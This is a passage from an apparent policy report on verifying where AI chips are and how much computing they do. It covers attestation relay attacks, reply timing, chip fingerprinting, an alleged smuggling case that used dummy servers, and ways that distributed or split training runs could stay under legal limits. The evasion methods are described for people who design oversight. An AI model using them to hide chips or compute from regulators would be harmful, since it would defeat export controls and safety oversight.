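A similar record can protect licenses and verifier results. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Google gives many of its login credentials a unique number and records each one when issuing it. A credential forged with a stolen key has no entry in the database, so Google can reject it. A regulator could do the same with licenses, although a chip would need a connection to the database to check them.

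A second signature forces a thief to obtain two keys. Caliptra requires both the vendor and the owner to sign its firmware. Purism sells computers with owner-controlled firmware, and its *No Central Signing Keys in PureBoot* argues that owners can replace their own keys whenever they need to. The owner's signature protects the owner from a thief who has the vendor's key, but it doesn't protect a regulator from an owner who has that key, because the owner can then supply both signatures. To protect the regulator, the second signature would have to come from the regulator or another outside party, who would need to be available whenever an urgent fix was ready and could block it.

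### One key for a whole generation

An owner who extracts the private key from one accelerator can lie about that accelerator, but an owner with the key that certifies a whole generation could lie about any number of them. Software in a CVM might open a session with a fake GPU because its certificate looked genuine. The server's composite report would include the fake, and a regulator who added up such reports would miscount the cluster's chips. If the chip's identity key also signed replies to location checks, those replies would be false too. The evidence from the different layers would be consistent because all of it relied on the same certificate.

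Evidence that doesn't depend on the stolen key would remain. If the key belonged to another company, the CPU's report would still carry a valid signature from Intel or AMD. Power meter readings don't depend on certificates, and an inspector could still see that a slot is empty. A stolen signing key is the clearest example in compute governance of a single cause that can make several layers fail at once, so a regulator who wants layered protection should check how many layers depend on the same key.

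Chipmakers can limit the damage by using more keys. Matrosov and Pagani counted six different Platform Keys across Acer's firmware and 154 across Lenovo's, and note that using many keys reduces the harm from losing one but makes them harder to guard. Suppose a chipmaker sells a million accelerators and each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year. With one key, the chance of losing all million is 1 percent. With 20 keys that are equally well protected and stored separately, the chance of losing at least one rises to 18 percent, but each theft affects only 50,000 chips. For a regulator, smaller, more frequent losses are probably better, since inspectors might manage to visit 50,000 chips. But this works only if the keys are stored separately, since a single leak can expose dozens, as MSI's did.

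The regulator also has to decide whether to keep relying on evidence it has already accepted. If it knows that a thief copied the key on May 1, it can still rely on reports it received in April. Microsoft could not say when its own signing key was stolen because it lacked the necessary logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping records of access to such keys for as long as they are in use and at least two years afterwards. A chipmaker that signed firmware with the same key for eight years would need to keep those records for at least ten years.

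## Can attestation show which rack and building a chip is in?

The signature on an attestation report shows which key was used to answer the challenge, but not where that key was at the time. A chip with a secret key and approved firmware can therefore still be in the wrong country. Evidence of location has to come from other sources, such as the time a reply takes, a record of which machine holds the chip, or an inspector's visit.

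### A genuine answer from the wrong machine

*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) described this problem for PCs with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A user wants to know whether her PC is running sound software, so she asks its TPM for a signed report. Malware on the PC forwards her request to a machine the attacker owns, and that machine's TPM returns a valid report about that machine. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't help, because it shows only that the signing key belongs to some genuine TPM. Parno called this a "cuckoo attack". The more general term is relay, which means passing off valid evidence from one device as evidence about another.

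Parno wrote the user's reasoning out in formal logic. Call the user's PC C, the attacker's machine M, and the TPM inside M T. The user reasons as follows:

1. C is physically secure, because she vouches for it herself.
2. C reports that it contains T, so T is in C.
3. A TPM in a physically secure machine is trustworthy, so T is trustworthy, and therefore C is too.

But T is really in M, where the attacker can tamper with it, so T is not trustworthy. A PC with an untrustworthy TPM is also untrustworthy. The same rules therefore prove both that C is trustworthy and that it isn't. The error is in step 2, where the user relies on a possibly compromised machine to identify its TPM.

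Disconnecting the PC from the network doesn't solve this, because an attacker who has extracted T's key can load it onto C in advance. Parno concluded that the user needs a better basis for step 2, either a direct hardware connection to the TPM or a statement from someone she trusts. For example, the manufacturer could print a hash of the TPM's key on the case for her to scan, although an attacker might cover it with a different hash.

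In compute governance, the building's owner may be the attacker. The regulator also usually has nobody on site to vouch for the machine, so it can't start from step 1.

Researchers are still working on the same problem in cloud computing. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers an attacker who obtains a genuine report from a machine they have access to and presents it with a reputable organization's published certificates. A verifier that checks the two separately will accept both. *PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a test in which two protected programs each derive a key from the hardware they run on. One encrypts a random number and the other tries to decrypt it, which works only if both are on the same machine. The test can expose a relay between machines, but it doesn't show where either machine is.

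### Timing the reply

Distance is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server sends a challenge and gets the signed answer t milliseconds later, the responder is at most

d = 200 × t / 2 kilometers

away. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the responder within about 1,000 kilometers. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, because a radio link can be faster than fiber. The limit would then be 1,500 kilometers.

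The servers that send these challenges, called landmarks, are in known places. Each reply gives a circle around one landmark, and the responder must be where the circles overlap. GPS is less suitable because, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, its signals often can't get through data-center walls and are too easy to spoof.

Suppose a chip is licensed for Singapore, and a landmark there gets its reply in 3 milliseconds, so the responder is within 300 kilometers. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers away, and a reply from there over fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds. Relaying the challenge to a chip in Hong Kong would not help the owner, because the extra distance would add delay.

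*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes evidence from reply times as one-sided. The owner can add delay but can't make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply therefore rules out distant places, but a slow one rules out very little. A chip in Singapore might answer slowly because the network is busy or because its owner wants to make the check useless. The regulator needs a rule for persistently slow replies, and could treat them like missing evidence.

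Ordinary delays also weaken the estimate. Suppose a chip is 100 kilometers from a landmark, but the cable takes a 250-kilometer route, and the network equipment and the chip's computation add 2.5 milliseconds. The reply takes 5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 500 kilometers. If the regulator knows that signing takes at least 2 milliseconds, it can subtract that time and reduce the limit to 300 kilometers. But an owner who found a way to sign faster could then make a distant chip look closer than it is.

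More landmarks make the location estimate more accurate. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports an estimate accurate to 79 kilometers for a B200 in a region with many landmarks, but only to 298 kilometers for an older V100 whose nearest landmark was farther away.

No realistic number of landmarks would identify a rack. Moving a chip one meter farther along a fiber adds 10 nanoseconds to the round trip, but delays in network equipment can easily vary by microseconds, each equivalent to 100 meters of fiber. Even countries can be too close together to tell apart. Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is just across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a 3-millisecond reply could come from either.

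The best-known proposal for locating AI chips by timing signals is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written by Brass and Aarne in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). According to Ansari, they estimated that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, is more cautious. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and argues that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

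### Which chip sent the reply?

A timing bound locates the device that computed the signature. If an owner has extracted a chip's key, a decoy in the licensed building can answer the challenges while the chip runs elsewhere.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by its physical quirks instead of a key. A program makes the processors inside a GPU race to update a shared counter. The order in which they reach it depends partly on tiny manufacturing differences, so it can serve as a fingerprint. A random number, or seed, changes each race so that the owner can't replay an old result. Before a chip is sold, the regulator would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds, then later challenge the chip with one of those seeds.

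Tee and Happel tested 24 of NVIDIA's H200 GPUs, running the program ten times per chip with each of two seeds. A single new run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better match from two runs identified it every time. The result is promising, but the sample is small, and they acknowledge that they still need to test more chips and check that the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

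Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which makes it hard to combine with a timing bound. A 1 percent variation is 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometers. To detect a move of 1,000 kilometers, the regulator would have to predict the run time to within about a third of a percent, and the owner would have to have no way to speed up the program. Parno rejected timing for a similar reason in 2008, when a TPM took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the Earth about four times.

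The regulator could time a fast signature and check the slow fingerprint separately. But unless the two are tied together, the owner could have a decoy in Singapore return the signature and the real chip in Hong Kong return the fingerprint.

### From a key to a street address

The regulator needs a chain of bindings to conclude that a chip is in a particular rack, and each binding is only as reliable as the party that vouches for it.

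| Binding | Evidence | Who vouches for it | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key to chip | Factory certificate | Chipmaker | Someone extracts the key |
| Chip to server | Platform certificate, topology report | Server maker, then whoever does repairs | A technician moves the chip |
| Server to rack | Facility inventory, network port, photographs | Data-center operator | The operator moves the server or edits the list |
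| Rack to building | Inspection, cameras | Inspector, or whoever controls the cameras | Someone stages the visit or moves the rack afterwards |

A platform certificate is a signed inventory, of the kind described earlier, that the server maker issues for a machine with a given serial number. An ordinary rack has no signing key, so the evidence binding a server to a rack, and the rack to a building, is mostly what people write down, photograph or see. Timing can support the binding between rack and building, but only by showing that the building is in the right region.

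In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ways to check that exported chips are where they should be. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. They rate video inspections lower, partly because an owner could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. Export documents come last because they are easy to forge.

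They also propose random return requests, in which the regulator names a chip and gives the owner a short time to send it back. An owner who has smuggled the chip abroad would have to retrieve it before the deadline. The regulator doesn't have to inspect the building and can examine the returned chip in its own laboratory. But the return only shows where that one chip could be sent from, and doesn't show which rack it was in.

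An inspector needs a list of what should be in the building. Without one, they might count 900 servers and not realize that there should be 1,000. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has records of how many chips an owner has received over time, but not generally of what is at each site now. Some approved foreign data centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and BIS could extend that duty to others.

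Between visits, the regulator could rely on seals and cameras. A numbered seal on a server case shows whether someone has opened it, and a seal fixed to both the server and the rack shows whether someone has separated them. A camera can show who did it and when. These measures are useful only if the regulator controls the supply of seals and receives the video directly.

Timing also can't track chips until someone installs them and connects them to a network. US authorities have tried to cover part of that gap by hiding tracking devices in server shipments they consider likely to be diverted, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which cites Reuters. A tracker reports only its own location, so someone who finds it can remove it and move the servers without it.

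### Using the cloud company as a witness

Parno's solution needs a trusted party to say which security chip is in which machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to the cloud company. Its goal is to let a remote user check that a confidential virtual machine (CVM) is running in a reputable company's guarded building, not somewhere an attacker could open the server.

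Their design combines two signed reports. Intel's technology signs one about the CVM, and a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud company vouches for the server. In the more demanding version, a tenant rents a whole server and controls its host software:

1. As the server starts, the CPU measures the host software, including a program that acts as a virtual TPM for the CVM. It records the results in the physical TPM.
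2. The physical TPM makes the virtual TPM's signing key available only if those measurements are correct.
3. The CVM includes a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its own report.
4. The verifier checks that both reports are fresh, refer to the same key and agree on the measurements they share.

Rezabek and colleagues mainly consider a relay attack, in which a dishonest tenant runs the CVM on a server at home and forwards only the requests for the TPM to an honest server in the cloud. Comparing measurements might not expose this, since two servers running the same software can record the same values. The link between the CVM's report and the virtual TPM's key is meant to prevent the relay. They prove that their design works even if the attacker controls the host software, provided their assumptions about the hardware and the cloud company hold. They also built a version on Google Cloud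 servers with Intel CPUs.

Those assumptions place a great deal of trust in the cloud company. It must certify only TPMs in its own buildings and must not physically attack its own servers. Someone must also erase the keys when a server leaves the building. Rezabek and colleagues argue that by cheating, a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain. When the company also manages the host software, as most customers want, the binding depends even more on its honesty.

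This could help a regulator when an AI developer rents servers from a large cloud company that has no stake in the developer's compliance. It would help little if the developer owned the building or the cloud company were itself under investigation. The company would have to issue separate certificates for each site before the evidence could identify a building. Because both reports cover the CPU side of the server, the regulator would still need to link the GPUs to the CVM.

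### The Supermicro prosecution

A US criminal case suggests what can happen when inspectors check a building but not the chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against a Supermicro co-founder who sat on its board, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). They allege that the three conspired to send AI servers to China in violation of export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that the company is not a defendant.

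According to Converge Digest, the indictment describes about $2.5 billion in server purchases in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say about $510 million worth of the servers went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. They allege the defendants concealed the scheme with false records, staged inspections and thousands of dummy servers.

The dummies were allegedly non-working replicas that stood in for servers already in China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the dummies carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that the indictment cites surveillance footage of two people moving labels between genuine and dummy equipment.

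If the allegations are true, the inspectors found the right serial numbers in the right place, but only the stickers connected those numbers to working chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works.

Inspectors could also ask a sample of servers to sign a random number, which a dummy without a chip can't do. Suppose a tenth of the servers at a site were dummies. A random sample of 50 would miss all of them with probability

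0.9^50 ≈ 0.005,

or about once in 200 inspections. The inspector has to choose the sample, and if the servers are in a warehouse, someone has to unpack them and turn them on.

An owner could still connect a dummy server to the internet and relay the challenge to the real server in China. Inspectors can prevent this by plugging their own computer directly into the server and timing the reply. If the real server is 2,600 kilometers away, a relay over fiber adds at least 26 milliseconds, which the inspectors would notice as long as the chip's normal signing time is short and predictable. The signature identifies the chip, and the timing links it to the exact place the inspectors are visiting.

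### Location rules and products in late 2026

A week after the Supermicro indictment became public, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act. The vote was 42–0, according to the bill's record on wtfvote.us. The bill's options for the Commerce Department include facility inspections, company attestations and timed replies, according to Newsroom America. "Attestation" here means a company's declaration about its chips, not a signed report from the chips.

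Rehman objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move equipment before they arrive, so the visits should be random or at very short notice. The Supermicro allegations support this, because staging an inspection takes preparation.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA told him privately that it could meet them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). NVIDIA had not said so publicly when that report appeared in mid-November. As of early December, Congress had not passed the annual defense bill that may include the act.

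NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, announced in December 2025, could also indicate which country a customer's chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). A regulator would need to know how the service determines this, because a location that the owner types into a dashboard is only a declaration and is easier to fake than a timed reply to an outside landmark.

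CSET recommends combining timed replies with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. It suggests that an independent, BIS-certified organization run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wants a single body to track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, because a measured location is useful only if the regulator knows the expected one.

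Location alone doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Neither a landmark server's measurements nor an inspector's check of serial numbers would distinguish the two cases.

This gap became more important on November 19, 2026, when a new US rule on remote access took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed.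 An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

The threshold can apply to several linked data centers together, so a single address may not show whether an operator has crossed it. The rule also covers changes of use after export. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

A chip can therefore stay in its approved rack while its owner breaks the rule by renting it to a different customer. To detect that, a regulator would need to know who the customers are, who owns them and how much computing each one uses. Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter customer checks and audits of the computing capacity cloud companies provide each customer. Both depend on business records, which a dishonest cloud company could falsify without moving any chips.

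## Why do limits on each chip not add up to a limit on a cluster?

The US rule on remote access depends on the total computing power that linked data centers provide to certain companies. Other rules set a threshold for a whole training run, such as 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in SB 53, California's 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models. No single chip comes close to either figure. To enforce such a rule with evidence from chips, a regulator has to combine the evidence from individual chips into a conclusion about all the chips that worked on one model. That step can fail even if every chip is genuine, runs approved firmware and reports its activity accurately.

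### The number no chip can report

Suppose firmware limits each chip to c operations in some period, and the limit works perfectly. If N chips work on a run and chip i performs xᵢ operations, then

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N ≤ N × c.

The regulator wants the total across N chips, each limited to c, to stay at or below C. The per-chip limit guarantees that only if N ≤ C / c, so the regulator also has to know how large N can be. Making the per-chip limit more secure doesn't help, because the limit contains no information about N.

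The chips can't supply N either. During training they repeatedly average their results, and the resulting list of numbers is the same length whether 100 or 29,000 chips contributed. The software that sets up the run may give each chip the number of others, but the owner controls that software. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a server's CPU may also lack information about the cluster as a whole, and network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them.

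Some rules can't be checked one execution at a time. A trace is the record of one execution of a system, and a trace property is a set of acceptable traces. A system has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced a broader category for policies that trace properties can't express. A hyperproperty is a set of trace properties, so it classifies whole collections of traces as acceptable or not. One of their examples is a service-level agreement on average response time. If a company promises an average below one second, a single three-second response doesn't settle whether it kept the promise. The secrecy standards McCullough studied are another example.

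If each chip's log counts as one trace, the requirement that the logs total at most C operations is a hyperproperty. A log that shows c operations is harmless in a group of 100 but part of a violation in a group of 29,000. An inspector can prove a violation with enough logs from the same run to exceed C, but needs all of the run's logs to prove compliance.

But this classification depends on what counts as an execution. An observer who could see the whole cluster as one machine would have a single log, and the limit would be an ordinary trace property of that log. Most proposals for enforcing a limit on clusters try to create this combined log or find a substitute for it.

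### 29,000 ordinary logs

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40 percent utilization, one chip performs

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day.

A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or some 29,000 chips for 100 days. (Shavit's estimates come out lower because they assume full utilization.)

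Each of those chips would log about 3.4 × 10^21 operations. Each chip in a job that used 290 chips for the same 100 days would log the same number, but that job would reach only 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold. A regulator who read ten logs from each job could not tell which logs came from the larger one.

A stricter limit per chip would waste most of the chips' capacity. Suppose a country has 600,000 H100s and the regulator doesn't know which of them work together. To rule out a run of 10^26 operations, it would have to limit each chip to 10^26 / 600,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 operations, or five days' work in every hundred.

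The regulator could instead keep a registry of chips and watch for large groups working together. Suppose the registry covers 95 percent of the 600,000. It then omits 30,000 chips, which is enough for the whole run. Everything the registered chips report could be true, and the regulator would still miss it. If a run needs n chips and the country has N, the registry has to cover more than

1 − n / N

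of them to leave too few for the run. The required coverage rises with the stock. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's AI computing at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. With that many chips, a registry would need to cover 99.8 percent.

Missing chips are dangerous only if someone can use them together, and a few in each of a thousand companies would be of little use. But smuggling can concentrate them in one organization. CSIS reports allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, though these were not H100s.

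A patient owner also needs fewer chips. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates how long such an owner might be willing to train. A run that takes too long will lose to one that starts later with better chips, better software and more money, which gives a maximum useful length of

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I).

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman estimates that T would be 740 days under a treaty that slowed all three. Over that period, the 10^26 run needs only about 3,900 chips. The registry of 600,000 chips would have to be 99.3 percent complete to prevent the run, so a treaty that slowed AI progress would also need a more complete registry.

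### Fixed sets

RAND's "Fixed Set" proposal would use hardware to put an upper bound on N. If a chip can exchange data quickly only with the other chips in its pod, the size of the pod limits the size of the run. A pod of 72 H100s would take 111 years to perform 10^26 operations.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes chips that test for unauthorized changes, such as an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they find any. A more flexible design gives each chip a cryptographic identity and a cap on how many others it may communicate with that only a regulator or other trusted party can change. Encryption could enforce either design. Chips would encrypt everything they send, and only permitted partners would receive the keys, so no switch would need a map of the whole network. Both designs must allow repairs, because a pod that rejected every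 replacement chip would shrink as its chips failed.

The guarantee assumes that little data can travel between pods by any route, including through the servers' CPUs. When separate groups of chips train copies of one model, they only have to exchange averaged results, so a few compromised devices could connect two pods even if all the other chips obeyed the rule. By contrast, an owner would have to defeat a license or an activity log on every chip.

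A pod can't be completely isolated if it serves customers, because their questions and the model's answers have to get in and out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests allowing more than 400 gigabits per second within a pod and about 1 megabit per second outside it. The aim is to make large training runs take about 100 times as long.

A limit this low would slow the training of a large model such as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In ordinary training, each copy of the model sends out its gradients, the proposed changes to all those numbers, at every step. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts one set of gradients at 1.34 terabytes. Sending it once at 1 megabit per second would take 124 days.

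Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a prototype from two servers with two GPUs each and measured the traffic between the servers. Ordinary training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Answering text questions produced about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second. They then tried DiLoCo, a training method designed to reduce communication. The servers exchanged results only once every 500 steps, and total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But each exchange still caused a burst of at least 150 megabytes per second, which an alarm set at 1 megabyte per second detected.

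That is encouraging, although a cluster has far more than four GPUs. Loading a model onto the servers also exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable", because the monitoring software runs on the owner's machines. They also warn that the gap between training and ordinary use may be smaller for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the best ones. Most of that work is running the model, which a bandwidth limit is meant to allow.

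### Metered licenses

A metered license permits a chip to do a stated amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or slows until it receives another license. The issuer signs every license, so it can add up the amounts without asking anyone how many chips there are. If every chip enforces this limit, the world's chips together can't do more work than the licenses allow.

Petrie designed a minimal version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update (*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, 2024). Petrie estimated that existing chips might support it within a year if they had three fairly common features: firmware verification, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off.

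The chip needs that memory partly because a license is a file that anyone can copy. If an owner could load a license for ten days' work onto ten chips, or ten times onto one chip, it would yield a hundred days' work and the issuer's total would be wrong. Digital money has the same problem, known as double spending. Naming a particular chip in the license prevents its use on other chips. Numbering the licenses prevents reuse on the same chip, provided that the chip remembers the last number it used and rejects any that isn't higher. An owner who could reset this memory could use old licenses again.

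These checks work when there is a single license issuer. If two governments could each license the same chip, both might approve ten days' work without knowing about the other's approval, so they would need a shared record. The meter also has to be accurate. It could count clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy or data moved to memory, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that counting several of these would make tampering harder.

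Even perfect licenses would limit the total work done by all chips, not the work that goes into one model. At the speed assumed above, 600,000 chips perform 10^26 operations in about five days, so a regulator who let them all work normally would license far more than that every month. Most of this work would be legal, consisting of thousands of smaller training runs and of models answering questions. The regulator would not know how much of the approved work went into any single model. It could limit the licenses each owner received, but then it would have to know which owners were really separate.

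### A shared ledger

A ledger of computing use might fill that gap. Each chip would regularly sign a statement of how many operations it had performed, and its owner would add the customer and the training run. The regulator could then total the operations for each run across all owners.

Suppose four companies each contribute 7,300 chips to one model for 100 days. Each company performs about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, well below a threshold of 10^26, but together they reach it. Four separate ledgers wouldn't reveal this, but a shared one would if all four companies gave the run the same name.

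A chip's signature can make its count of operations trustworthy, but the owner reports which run those operations belong to, and an owner trying to stay under a limit has an obvious reason to misreport it. Chips with cryptographic identities could help by recording which other chips they exchanged data with. Each chip's list would cover only its own exchanges, but a regulator could combine the lists into a map of the network and look for groups of chips larger than the owners had declared. The map would miss a connection between two chips if the data passed through a CPU or ordinary storage on the way.

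The ledger also needs every chip to be on the registry. If a registered chip sends nothing, the regulator can notice and investigate, but it has no reason to expect anything from a chip it doesn't know about. According to Rahman, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines ownership records with built-in hardware mechanisms. That makes sense, because the records list the chips and the hardware provides evidence of what each chip did.

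A complete ledger would reveal much about who was building what. Sastry and Heim (2024) warn that poorly designed compute governance could threaten privacy and centralize power, and a database of every company's AI work is open to both objections. The regulator could reduce the danger by collecting totals instead of details, but it would then be harder to notice a run hidden under several names.

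### Training transcripts

In Shavit's scheme, the snapshot on a chip contains part of the neural network, and the numbers in it result from everything the run has done so far on all its chips. You can't read the number of operations from them directly, but if the owner must produce a transcript that would lead to exactly those numbers, the transcript reveals the size of the run. One chip's record can then be enough to expose a violation, which would be impossible if the record contained only a count of operations.

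**Splitting a run over time.** An owner could divide a run of 10^26 operations into ten runs of 10^25, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights made by a known generator from a short seed, so that an inspector can confirm that no earlier training went into them. This would also rule out the legitimate and very common practice of continuing to train existing models. A regulator who wanted to allow that would have to link each run's training transcript to the previous run's and add up the operations along the chain.

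If several owners each lend a few chips to a training run, an inspection of any one owner is less likely to find a chip used in it. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from all their chips. For a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, the sample would grow from 60 chips a year for an owner with 100,000 H100s to about 6,000 a year for a world with ten million. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so six inspectors would be enough. Collusion among owners is therefore manageable for the largest runs, as long as the list of chips is complete.

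Checking that a transcript is honest is much harder. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the run itself, so inspectors would repeat only some segments. They would start from the saved weights Wᵢ, train for k steps with the data in the transcript, and compare their result W′ᵢ₊ₖ with the owner's Wᵢ₊ₖ. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match, so they would accept the segment if

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

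for some small tolerance ε. Researchers originally developed this test to prove who had trained a model, and others soon found ways to fool it. A regulator's task is harder still, because the cheater knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the run cost. When Shavit was writing in 2023, nobody had a method that was both efficient and provably secure.

Shavit suggests having the owner record a hash of the training data and settings on the chip before training. To cheat, the owner would then have to invent a false transcript before knowing which weights it had to produce. But in some kinds of reinforcement learning, the model generates the training data during training, so the owner can't hash it beforehand. Inspectors could also keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, which might deter owners from cheating even if the scheme isn't proven secure.

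### Training across distant sites

If a large run has to happen in one place, a regulator can find N by counting the chips in large buildings. Many proposed rules rely on this. Executive Order 14110, in force in the US from October 2023 to January 2025, required owners to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at the speed used above. According to Rahman, only chips with very fast connections between them counted as a cluster. The 29,000 chips in the example would have fallen below the threshold even in a single building, although the developer would have had to report a training run above 10^26 operations.

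A training run no longer has to happen in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that NVIDIA tested training between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Smaller groups have trained models over the ordinary internet.

| Training run | Parameters | How the sites were connected | Operations |
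|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Not given | Nearby buildings | Not given |
| NVIDIA's test | 340 billion | Two data centers 1,000 km apart | Not given |
| Prime Intellect, INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Internet | 6 × 10^22 |
| Pluralis, volunteer network | 7.5 billion | Internet | Not given |
| Covenant AI, Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 |

The two ways of connecting sites raise different problems for a regulator. Large companies can lay their own fiber. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical training run across 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of cable, using 10 gigawatts of power and performing 5 × 10^28 operations. Each pair of neighboring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. But Epoch estimated the network's cost at $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and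 the added training time at no more than 5 percent. A regulator could still find these sites, because each would draw at least 300 megawatts, but it might count them as 23 separate clusters instead of one.

Training over the internet could involve much smaller sites. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way would take 5,000 years over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second. DiLoCo and its successors avoid most of the waiting by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes and continue from the result. Exchanging results every 500 steps instead of every step reduces the traffic 500-fold, with only a small loss of quality in the original experiments. Developers can also compress the data they send. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) remarks that progress in this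 area may be greater than many researchers realize.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated what a rich developer could do with such methods if owners had to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, the strictest proposal in the literature. In the simulation, a developer could exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold with about $31 million of hardware spread over unregistered sites, and California's 10^26 threshold with about $3.8 billion. Neither law limits cluster size, so these figures show what would happen if a regulator relied on cluster registration to find the runs.

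The simulation extrapolates a long way. Rahman based the simulation's main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but some simulated runs use thousands of sites. The largest run over the internet that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, performed about 1/200 of 10^26 operations. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures above 10^26 quite uncertain.

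Epoch seems less concerned, mainly because it considers a different kind of developer. It found that training runs over the internet were growing about 20-fold a year but used a thousandth as much computing power as the largest runs. It doubts that volunteers and small companies will catch up this decade, though it has no such doubts about the technology. Volunteers could still matter well below the frontier. Folding@home, a project that simulated proteins on donated computers, had 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Epoch estimates that a network that fast could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold.

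*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that fixed sets will lose their effectiveness as distributed training improves, because an owner could divide a run into tasks that each obey the limit. How much they lose depends on how much data the pods may exchange. In Rahman's simulation, reducing each site's connection from 100 megabits per second to 10 raised the hardware cost of a 10^25 run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. A limit of 1 megabit per second would presumably raise it further. A fixed set that allows ordinary internet speeds offers little protection against distributed training, but one with a much lower limit could still be effective, at least until the training methods improve again.

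### What distribution costs the evader

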